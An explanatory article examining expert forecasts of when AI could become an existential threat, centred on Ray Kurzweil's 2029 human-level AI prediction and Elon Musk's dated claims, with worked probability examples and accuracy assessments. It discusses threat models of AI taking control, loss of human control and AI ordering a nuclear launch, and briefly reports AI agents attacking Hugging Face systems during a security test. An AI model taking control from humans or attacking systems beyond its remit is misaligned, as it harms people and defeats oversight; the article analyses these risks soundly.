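# When could AI become an existential threat? Expert estimates and the 2030 claims of Ray Kurzweil and Elon Musk

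## What does a date for an AI threat predict?

The dates given by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who works for Google, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, are mainly for when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed human intelligence. They are often said to be predictions that AI will become an existential threat to humanity by 2030. Kurzweil's date, 2029, is for AI that matches human intelligence, and he does not link it to a catastrophe. Musk's date is mainly for AI that is smarter than all humans together, which is also a different event from the end of humanity.

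The two men's views are easy to conflate. A Time magazine round-up of prominent people's opinions on AI lists Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 just before Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat", so a hasty reader could take 2029 as the date of the threat. Articles have also attached different events to 2030. Engadget's *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* (2016) attributes to Musk, Kurzweil and the physicist Stephen Hawking a prediction of conscious machines by that year. In *Már 2030-ban elkezdhet fenyegetni minket az AI* ("AI could start threatening us as early as 2030"), Králl (2026) wrote on the Hungarian news site Index that AI might surpass human intelligence and begin improving itself in 2030, or perhaps only in 2045, and then turned directly to the dangers.

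People worried about AI long before anyone proposed these dates. In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that if thinking machines were possible, people should at some stage expect them to take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could overtake people. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any rapid rise in AI ability that AI systems cause by improving AI systems. Kurzweil's books brought the idea to a wider public, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) recounts, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that such machines would pose an existential threat.

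### What the words mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible loss of control over its own future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. The existential outcomes it lists for AI are extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Permanently losing control to machines would probably count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived on, but an AI-designed plague that killed a billion people might not, because humanity could recover.

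Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as humans in most or all intellectual tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses a strict definition, which requires human levels of intelligence across all the cognitive tasks that people can perform. The AI scientists whose opinions appear in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) were asked about a looser standard, AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A system might meet the looser standard many years before the strict one, so two forecasters who expect exactly the same technical progress can report different years for "human-level AI".

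Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the definition depends on AI's effects rather than its range of abilities, a collection of narrow systems could be transformative before anyone builds AGI. AGI itself might not be transformative for some time if firms are slow to adopt it.

Bostrom defined superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. "Singularity" has a less settled meaning. Kurzweil uses it for the merging of human and machine intelligence, which he expects in 2045. In Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* (the "prophet" of the singularity), he expects AI to become part of people, not to replace them. Králl uses the word for the moment when machines overtake people and start improving themselves, so Kurzweil's 2045 date is not a forecast of the event Králl describes.

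*Artificial Intelligence: A Clarification of Misconceptions, Myths and Desired Status* points out that predictions about undefined entities are vague and that nobody can evaluate them systematically. If a forecaster hasn't defined what is supposed to arrive, nobody can later determine whether it did.

### Three predictions behind one year

Someone who says "2030" about AI may be predicting when a capability, such as AGI, will exist. They may instead mean the year when AI systems in operation *could* cause an existential catastrophe, whether or not one ever happens. Or they may be giving the probability that such a catastrophe will have happened by the end of 2030.

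The danger could begin before AGI arrives. A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI might lead to human extinction, is that AI need not be human-level, general or superintelligent to become an existential risk. *Trust and Cooperation* argues that the danger depends more on an AI's power than on its intelligence, so an AI well below human level would be enough if people put it in charge of something that could destroy humanity. The danger could also begin after AGI arrives, because an AI that does intellectual work as well as a person would still be several steps away from being able to overpower everyone.

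We also can't predict when a catastrophe will happen from the date it became possible. Historians can say roughly when nuclear arsenals became large enough to wreck civilization, but no one has been able to use that date to predict when a nuclear war would start.

Musk has kept the three predictions separate at least once. In remarks reported in Turkish by Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı* ("AI warning from Elon Musk"), he expected AI to pass the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years and said people might lose control of it within ten. He called the risk of catastrophe or extinction "not zero", with extraordinary abundance the most likely outcome. Headlines tend to blur these predictions. The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* is about a capability, but its subheading describes the existential threat as much closer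 than people had predicted. Academic writing can blur them too. The conclusion of *Rise of artificial general intelligence* predicts that machines will reach general human intelligence around 2030, and the next sentence places humanity at a crossroads between extinction and immortality "in the near future". The passage gives a year only for human-level intelligence, but a reader could easily take it as the year for extinction.

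### Reading a forecast as a probability that builds up

An invented forecaster makes the differences easier to see. Suppose she holds these beliefs:

| By the end of | AGI exists | AI could cause an existential catastrophe | AI has caused an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 2040 | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| 2070 | 80% | 65% | 10% |

Each figure is the cumulative chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year, so the figures can level off over time but never fall. The 50% for AGI by 2040 includes the 10% for AGI by 2030, so she gives a 40% chance to 2031 through 2040. She gives another 30% to 2041 through 2070, and the remaining 20% covers both a later arrival and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

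Her beliefs about 2030 would support three different headlines. She gives a 10% chance that AGI will exist by then, a 4% chance that AI will be able to end or permanently disempower humanity, and a 0.2% chance that it will already have done so. A headline could accurately say that each "may" happen by 2030, though she considers the first fifty times as likely as the last.

It also hides disagreement between people. A second forecaster might put AGI by 2030 at 60%. Both could honestly say that AGI "may arrive by 2030", even though the second expects it and can sensibly plan on it, while the first considers it unlikely but worth insuring against. If 2031 begins without AGI, neither will have said anything false. Their probabilities are needed to judge which forecaster was closer, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence.

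A usable forecast of a catastrophe needs both a probability and a deadline, because a 20% chance by 2030 would be a far greater emergency than a 20% chance over several centuries. Public statements often include only one of the two. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, gave no probability when he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Musk's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", reported for Fortune by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’*, has no deadline.

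Sometimes the deadline is unclear. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, relayed a warning from people in the industry that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". The phrase was written in September 2026, so it could mean before 2030 or by 2036.

### Medians and conditions

Forecasters often summarize their probabilities with a median year, the year by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. The invented forecaster's median for AGI is 2040, which means she gives even odds that it comes later. She also gives a one-in-five chance that it comes after 2070 or never, so it would be wrong to say that she predicts AGI in 2040. Somebody who was almost certain that AGI would arrive between 2038 and 2042 could have the same median. The scientists in the World Economic Forum article are an example of a wide spread,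 since they strongly expected the technology this century but thought it very difficult to say when.

A forecaster's median date can also move without her changing her mind. If 2030 passes without AGI, the invented forecaster has to drop the 10% she had given to the years up to then and rescale the remaining 90%. Her chance of AGI by 2040 falls from 50% to about 44% (40 divided by 90). If she spreads her expectations evenly over the years between 2040 and 2070, her median moves from 2040 to 2045. This can look like a retreat from a failed prediction, but the later date follows from her original forecast and the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2030.

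Her probability of a catastrophe reaches 10% by 2070. If she doubts that it will ever pass 50%, she has no median year for the catastrophe, meaning a year by which she thinks it is as likely as not. A person can be alarmed enough to change career and still have no date for the event that alarms them. The only date they can offer is for the capability, and readers need to be told that.

Some surveys ask when an event will happen, assuming that it happens at some point. Suppose the invented forecaster splits her last 20% for AGI evenly between "after 2070" and "never". Leaving out the 10% chance that AGI never comes moves her median from 2040 to about 2039. The shift would be much larger for someone who thought there was a 40% chance of AGI never arriving, and their conditional median would make them seem far more confident about AGI than they were.

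Conditions matter more in forecasts of catastrophe. If the invented forecaster thinks AI can cause an existential catastrophe only once AGI exists, her 0.2% for 2030 is a 10% chance that AGI arrives by then multiplied by a 2% chance that, if it does, it has led to catastrophe by the end of 2030. She could express the same belief as "a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2030, if AGI arrives by then" or "a 0.2% chance of catastrophe by 2030". Quoting the 2% without its condition makes the risk look ten times as large.

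In a much-quoted 2023 survey result, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI that can outperform humans on all tasks is developed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports this figure. The result does not include the odds that such AI will exist or a year for the outcome, so it cannot be turned into a chance of extinction by 2030 without assumptions about both.

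Headlines have little room for such qualifications. In November 2026, the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle published *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), which reported on an essay by the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic. He had written of serious threats to human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods. The headline includes a probability and a deadline, which most do not, but "risk to humanity" could mean anything from the loss of a power grid to extinction. It is also unclear whether the 50% is the chance of the harm itself or the chance of harm once some other event has taken place.

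## What did Ray Kurzweil predict for 2029?

Kurzweil predicts that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. He has written about AI as an existential threat since at least 2005, but he does not appear ever to have said when it might become one.

### The same year in three books

In the late 1980s Kurzweil wrote that machines would greatly exceed human intelligence sometime in the first half of the twenty-first century. He made more specific predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which has a chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. One milestone was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with people and a machine and tries to identify the machine. He wrote that by 2019 there would be frequent reports of computers passing the test, though not under rigorous conditions. By 2029 machines would pass it routinely, and people would still be arguing about whether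 machine intelligence was equal to their own.

Kurzweil kept 2029 as the year AI would pass the Turing test in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he again expected AI to reach human intelligence by then. When he repeated the date in March 2024, before that book came out, Musk replied with a faster timetable.

Kurzweil has kept the date at 2029 for a quarter of a century, but the event he predicts is less fixed. He treats passing a rigorous Turing test as proof of human-level intelligence, so he counts the two as the same event. But a program might imitate a person in conversation for hours and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Someone with a stricter definition of AGI could reasonably say that it had not arrived even if a machine passed the test in 2029.

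### From computer prices to a date

Kurzweil began studying technology trends to time his own inventions better. He had concluded that technology businesses often fail because their products come out at the wrong time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. He calls the pattern he found the law of accelerating returns. It holds that an evolutionary process, which for him includes technology, speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Kurzweil argues that this produces exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling at regular intervals, and that in computing even the intervals get shorter.

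Any single technology eventually stops improving. Vacuum tubes stopped getting faster and cheaper, and transistors replaced them. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in the history of computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each improved rapidly and then levelled off, but he believes that together they form one long exponential curve. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by about 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow them.

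To get a date for human-level AI, he applied this trend to the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In the 2005 book, he estimated that a personal computer of the time could do a little over a billion (10⁹) calculations per second and projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶, or ten million billion, by 2025. That ten-million-fold improvement would require about 23 doublings in 20 years, or one roughly every ten months.

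He then needed to know how much computing a brain does. Nobody can measure this directly, so he scaled up from small regions whose functions researchers had reproduced on computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec had analysed the part of the retina that processes images. It detects edges and movement about ten million times a second, and Moravec thought a computer would need about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that piece of tissue, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A model of human hearing led to about the same figure, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum led to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to be safe.

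The three estimates agree quite well, but each takes a small piece of the nervous system and assumes that the rest is about as easy to imitate. Researchers had chosen those pieces partly because they could already model them, so the parts of the brain that handle planning or language might need far more computing. Kurzweil's figure for simulating every connection between neurons in detail is 10¹⁹, a thousand times higher, but he thinks only copying a particular person's mind would require that much.

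On the 2005 figures, $1,000 of computing would match a brain in 2025. Kurzweil moved this up to about 2020 because specialized chips and idle computers on the internet could supply more calculations for the same money. He then allowed about ten more years for the software, which gives roughly 2030, close to his 2029 date. He expected brain scans to give researchers a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, which they could then reproduce in a machine.

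### Which assumptions move the date

The year in which $1,000 of computing matches a brain depends only weakly on the estimate of the brain's speed. Suppose a brain does 10¹⁸ calculations per second, a hundred times Kurzweil's figure. Matching it would take about 6.6 more doublings, so if computing per dollar doubles once a year, the date moves from 2025 to 2031 or 2032. If his figure is a hundred times too high, the date moves to 2018. Brain estimates that differ by a factor of ten thousand therefore give dates only about 13 years apart.

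Kurzweil calculated that if he had underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, the singularity would come about 8 years later, and if by a factor of a billion, about 21 years later. These delays are shorter than the 10 and 30 years that a steady doubling each year would give, because he expects the doublings to come faster and faster.

The growth rate matters much more. If computing per dollar doubled every two years instead of every ten months, the 23 doublings that Kurzweil needed from 2005 would take until about 2051.

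Kurzweil's 2029 date combines a hardware forecast with his judgement that the software would take a decade. The charts of computer prices for which he is known support only the hardware forecast. If the software took 30 years instead, human-level AI would arrive around 2050, even if his hardware figures were exactly right.

### Objections to the method

Some critics doubt that the growth is really exponential. Kurzweil uses a list of 28 milestones, which the physicist Theodore Modis compiled from other people's lists of major events, as evidence that change has been accelerating since the beginning of life. But Modis himself argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and that growth which looks exponential is usually the early part of a curve that flattens. World population and American oil production both looked exponential for a time. Kurzweil accepts that computing must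 hit a limit eventually, but he calculates that the laws of physics allow vastly more computing than the singularity requires. His calculation doesn't show that engineers will find a replacement for each technology on schedule.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, attacked the software assumption in a 2011 article for *Technology Review* that he wrote with Mark Greaves. He was arguing against a singularity by 2045, but if he was right, human-level AI would not arrive by 2029 either. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that neuroscience had barely begun to explain the brain and would have to speed up enormously to finish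 by 2045. He expected a "complexity brake" to slow it instead, because the brain is so complicated and human understanding of it so limited. The neuroscientist David Linden made a similar criticism of the 2005 book, arguing that data about the brain may be growing exponentially, but insight into how it works is growing only linearly.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Kurzweil wrote that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and had not addressed the book's arguments.

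Kurzweil anticipated much of the objection in 2005. He argued that researchers could reproduce what a brain region does without simulating every neuron in it, and that a lot of the brain is repetitive. The cerebellum, for example, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. He also thought that specialists tend to be too pessimistic because they forget how much their tools will improve. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish sequencing it in 15 years.

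The genome is an imperfect comparison, however. Everyone in 1990 knew what a complete sequence would consist of and how much of it remained, so they could work out how much time a faster sequencing machine would save. In 2011 nobody knew how much of the brain was left to understand, which makes it hard to extrapolate to a finishing date.

Developers have since built AI software mainly from scratch, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Today's leading systems learn from enormous quantities of text and other data. This weakens Allen's objection, since developers have so far avoided the obstacle that worried him most. It also supports Kurzweil's forecast in one respect, because these systems would have been impossible without the growth in computing he predicted. But he expected the software to come largely from studying the brain, so even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will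 have been partly wrong about how it was developed.

### Where 2045 comes from

For the singularity, Kurzweil compared the computing people buy in a year with all the human brains in the world. He projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and people would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so a year's hardware could do about 10²⁶ calculations per second, the same as ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each.

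Kurzweil said this would not be the singularity, because it would not yet have profoundly expanded human intelligence. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A year's spending on computing would then buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which is why he chose 2045 as the date of the singularity.

Kurzweil's milestone for the early 2030s is only a total of computing hardware, and even idle processors would count towards it. Musk's prediction sounds a lot like it, but is about AI that is smarter than all humans together.

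### What he says about danger

Kurzweil is an optimist about technology, but he takes existential risk seriously. In 2005 he described a succession of dangers. The first was that terrorists or others might engineer a deadly virus. He expected this danger to end in the 2020s, when microscopic robots would be able to destroy any virus in the body. Such robots could become a greater danger if they copied themselves out of control. He thought strong AI, his term for AI at or above human level, would eventually provide a defence against them, but that an "unfriendly" strong AI would be an even more serious existential risk. He gave no date for that risk.

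Kurzweil also wrote that intelligence is inherently impossible to control, so the safeguards people had proposed for microscopic robots would not work on strong AI. No one could yet guarantee that future AI would have human values, but he expected AI to develop within human society, and increasingly within human bodies and brains, and to take on society's values as it did so. He therefore thought the best protection was to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge among people.

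Kurzweil opposed halting the technology. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce a broad ban, and even then some people would continue in secret, while responsible researchers would lose the tools they might have used to develop defences.

Kurzweil returned to these questions in the "Peril" chapter of the 2024 book. He discusses nuclear weapons, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and distinguishes people deliberately misusing AI from AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. He remains cautiously optimistic.

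Kurzweil describes unfriendly AI as at least as intelligent as people, and he separately predicts AI that intelligent by 2029. A reader could combine these statements to infer that the danger he describes might begin at about that time, but this would not give the probability that a catastrophe would follow.

His timetable raises a problem for his reassurance that AI will be part of humanity. He believes that AI will go well beyond human intelligence after matching it. If it matches people in 2029 and the merger isn't far advanced until 2045, AI could be more capable than people and still largely separate from them for up to 16 years. The gradual merger Kurzweil expects would narrow the gap between them, but in the early years it would be hard to rely on AI being part of humanity.

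### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking, runs the bet. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins, according to Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*.

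Alan Turing left many details of his test open, including how long the interviews should last. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets rules for these. A committee of three, with one member for each side of the wager and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human contestants. Each judge chats by text for two hours with the computer and two hours with each contestant, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The contestants and the computer all try to seem human, and all may invent a life story.

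To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a machine indistinguishable from a person could easily fail a single trial, because the judges would in effect be ranking four people and, ties aside, the machine would have only an even chance of finishing in the top two. The rules require at least three trials in each session but do not specify how to combine the results, so the committee might have to decide.

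These terms are much stricter than those of most contests in which someone has announced a pass. In 2014 the organizers of one event declared that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil tried the program and found it lacking. He did not claim to have won the bet, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

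The bet was still open in April 2026, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win it. In September 2025, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test in time (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). A win would be good evidence that machines can hold long conversations as people do. It would be much weaker evidence that they can run a company or do original science, and almost no evidence that they could overpower humanity.

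### How often has he been right?

Kurzweil has said that 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) were correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, sought an independent check in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the 2009 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers worked with him directly, and a separate group graded the statements through the website Youtopia.

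He repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, this time dividing them into 105 statements. Of the 34 volunteers who returned grades, 24 graded the full list. The results, reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, were considerably worse.

| Predictions for | Graded by | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
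| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | not given | not given |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The 2019 percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding. The volunteers graded 52% of that year's predictions as plainly false.

Part of the gap between Kurzweil's grade and the others comes from how each side counted. If one prediction fails and three others that depend on it fail too, he might record one error where Armstrong's volunteers record four. Many of the predictions are also vague, so someone who reads "computers are common" generously will give a better mark than someone who expects one in every home. But counting and wording are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 86% and 42%. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for such specific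 claims about a decade ahead, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

Five of the 2019 predictions got only "false" grades from the volunteers who assessed them. All five were about lifelike virtual presence and touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. A commenter on Armstrong's first results noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate how fast hardware and biology would change and did much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation. Human-level AI is partly a software prediction, so his 2029 forecast may be more reliable than the overall percentages suggest. But recognizing speech is a far narrower task than matching the full range of human abilities.

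Several readers of the gradings also suggested that Kurzweil tends to predict things too early, since many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If he is consistently ten years early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, it would arrive in 2059.

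## What has Elon Musk predicted for 2030?

Musk's main prediction for 2030 is that AI will be smarter than all humans combined. Since March 2024, the dates he has repeatedly given for this have fallen between 2028 and 2031. He appears to have put both a probability and a timeframe on AI annihilating humanity only once, in March 2025, when he said "5 to 10 years", meaning 2030 to 2035.

Where Musk gave a number of years, the deadlines below count from when he spoke. "Missed" means he was still describing the event as in the future after the deadline.

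| Date | Occasion | Event predicted | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Comment on Edge.org | "Something seriously dangerous" | 2019, or 2024 at most | No existential disaster by either date |
| July 2020 | *New York Times* interview | AI vastly smarter than humans | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| March 2024 | Post on X | AI smarter than any one human; than all humans combined | 2025; 2029 | Missed; open |
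| April 2024 | Interview | The same two events | End of 2025; about 2030 | Missed; open |
| October 2024 | Conference in Riyadh | AI can do anything a human can; anything all humans combined can | Late 2025 or 2026; three years later | Probably missed; open |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | AI smarter than the smartest human; than all humans combined | 2026 or 2027; 2029 or 2030 | Open |
| March 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | 10% to 20% chance that killer robots annihilate humanity | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
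| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | AI smarter than any human; than all of humanity | End of 2026 or 2027; 2030 or 2031 | Open |
| June 2026 | Post on X | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2030 or 2031 | Open |
| July 2026 | *Economist* interview | AI smarter than all humans combined; humans no longer in control | About 2031; about 2036 | Open |
| August 2026 | Talk to staff at Cursor | AI smarter than a human; than all of humanity | End of 2026 or 2027; 2030 or 2031 | Open |
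| November 2026 | Post on X | Superintelligence | Already here | Disputed |

Musk explicitly gave a date for a danger from AI only in November 2014 and March 2025. He came close in the July 2026 interview. His other statements give dates for AI capabilities.

### The deleted comment of 2014

In November 2014, a comment by Musk appeared briefly on Edge.org, below a piece about AI featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote, adding that it was ten years at most. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reports that he meant the message to be private. Benson (2014), in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*, describes it as an email to the site's publisher, John Brockman. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that Musk's spokespeople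 confirmed it.

The surviving copies differ slightly. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* quotes Musk on progress in "artificial intelligence (I'm not referring to narrow AI)", where SlashGear has "artificial general intelligence". The sentence about the timeframe is the same in both.

Musk's prediction could mean that something dangerous would happen within five to ten years, or only that there would be a real risk of it by then. He didn't say what would count as seriously dangerous. In *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, Reese took him to be worried about the kind of AI seen in films, which Reese thought was a century or more away.

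A smaller event might satisfy the prediction. In September 2026, Musk pointed to AI agents that had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test by OpenAI. But that attack took place in July 2026, about 20 months after the latest date he had predicted, and it was far less serious than an existential catastrophe.

### The exchange with Ted Cruz

Musk gave his other dated warning on the podcast Verdict with Ted Cruz, hosted by the Republican senator, in an episode released on 17 March 2025. Cruz asked how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. The campaign group ControlAI quotes Musk as answering "20% likely, maybe 10%" and giving a timeframe of "5 to 10 years".

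The Singju Post's transcript leaves out the 20% and gives the timeframe as "Actually 10 years". It is probably wrong, because The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* has the same figures as ControlAI. Musk also described the glass as "80 to 90% full" a moment later, which fits a risk of 10% to 20%.

Cruz told the story again on *The View* in September 2026. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dated the podcast to "back in January", which would move the window to 2031–2036.

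It's unclear what the five to ten years refers to. Musk may have meant a 10% to 20% chance that the annihilation happens in that period. He may instead have meant that it becomes possible then, since Cruz next asked whether he saw "a world where that's possible" and Musk agreed. On either reading, 2030 is only the start of the window. If the risk were spread evenly across the window, the chance of annihilation by the end of 2030 would be roughly 2% to 3%.

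Musk has also given similar estimates without a deadline. In Riyadh he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, and on Rogan's podcast he put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%, Deccan Herald reports. At a 2025 event for Tesla owners, he gave a 10% chance of a situation like the *Terminator* films, in a clip collected by Gigafact's *Elon Musk*.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If the risk is 10% to 20% by 2035 and also 10% to 20% over all time, almost none of it falls after 2035, when Musk expects AI to be far more powerful. He probably gives the same rough figure whatever the exact question is.

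In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk said people might lose control of AI within ten years, which means by about 2036 rather than 2030. He called it arrogant to think that they could control something so much more capable than themselves, according to InternetUA's *Люди більше не контролюватимуть суперінтелект* (2026) ("People will no longer control superintelligence"). If people lost control for good, that would count as an existential catastrophe, but Musk doesn't describe it as one. He thinks AI with the right values would look after human interests even if humans weren't in charge.

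He was less forthcoming in September 2026 at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Asked whether everyone would be dead in ten years, he joked that everyone would die one day anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* ("Elon Musk's witty answer to the AI threat"). He also described a specific danger, AI taking control of military systems and ordering the launch of a nuclear weapon, but gave no date for it.

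### The dates for smarter machines

In 2020, Musk told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, but added "that doesn’t mean that everything goes to hell in five years". He expected things to become "unstable or weird", as The Independent reported.

Musk set his current two milestones in March 2024, just after Kurzweil repeated on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI would reach human level by 2029. Musk replied on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, a far more demanding milestone than Kurzweil's for the same year. Musk had once forecast AGI by 2029, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*.

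He has repeated the two milestones with small changes ever since. At Davos in January 2026, he told Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year and would be "no later than next year", and that it would be smarter than all of humanity in five years (The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here*). The same month he said he was "confident" about 2030 for all humans combined. In June, replying on X to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he said four to five years, according to Dunya News' *AI technology will soon surpass human intelligence, predicts Musk* (2026). In August he went back to "2030 or 2031" when he spoke to employees of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that he had recently bought.

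When Cruz asked on the podcast what life would be like in ten years, Musk said AI would be smarter than the smartest human. He was describing the world of 2035 and not necessarily saying when AI would first overtake people, so his answer doesn't necessarily contradict what he had told Rogan only weeks earlier, that it would take a year or two.

### How he reaches the numbers

Musk rarely explains his dates in detail. In 2014 he wrote that AI progress was close to exponential, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, the London AI company, had no idea how fast it was. He told Cruz that his ten-year forecast was "based on the current rate of improvement".

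Musk came closest to a calculation in Riyadh, where he said AI was getting ten times better per year and so would be 10,000 times better in four years, or maybe 100,000. Four tenfold increases do make 10,000, but he didn't say what was getting ten times better. Researchers can measure the computing power used to train a system, the price of running it or its score on a test, but these change at different rates and none of them converts into a multiple of human intelligence.

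Even taken at face value, a rate of ten times a year doesn't lead to Musk's dates. Suppose that an AI system is as intelligent as one person in 2026 and that intelligence adds up, so that matching everyone alive requires a system 8 billion times better. At ten times a year, that would take almost ten years, until about 2036. Musk usually allows three to five years between these two milestones, which is enough time for a 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold improvement.

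Musk could close the gap by counting copies of a system. A company able to run a million copies of a human-level system would start with the equivalent of a million people, and a further 10,000-fold improvement over four years would bring the total to more than 8 billion. Musk has not said he counts this way, and a million copies of one system might be much less useful than a million people who all know different things. Kurzweil, by contrast, published the estimates behind his dates, so critics can change one and see how much the dates change.

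Musk seems to have given no reasoning for his 10% to 20% chance of disaster. The columnist in The Spectator asked how he could assign a probability, given that nobody could second-guess an AI more intelligent than all of humanity. That objection goes too far. A weak chess player can't foresee how a grandmaster will win, but can still use the results of earlier games to give sensible odds. There is no comparable record for an AI disaster, but a forecaster can instead estimate the chance of each step that would have to go wrong and multiply those chances together. Musk has not published such an estimate.

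### Missed deadlines

Musk predicted in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans by the end of 2025, and in March and April 2024 that it would be smarter than any human by then. By his own account these forecasts failed, because at Davos a few weeks after that date he still spoke of this as a future event. In Riyadh he predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can by October 2026 at the latest. In August 2026 he still expected AI to be smarter than a human by the end of that year or in 2027.

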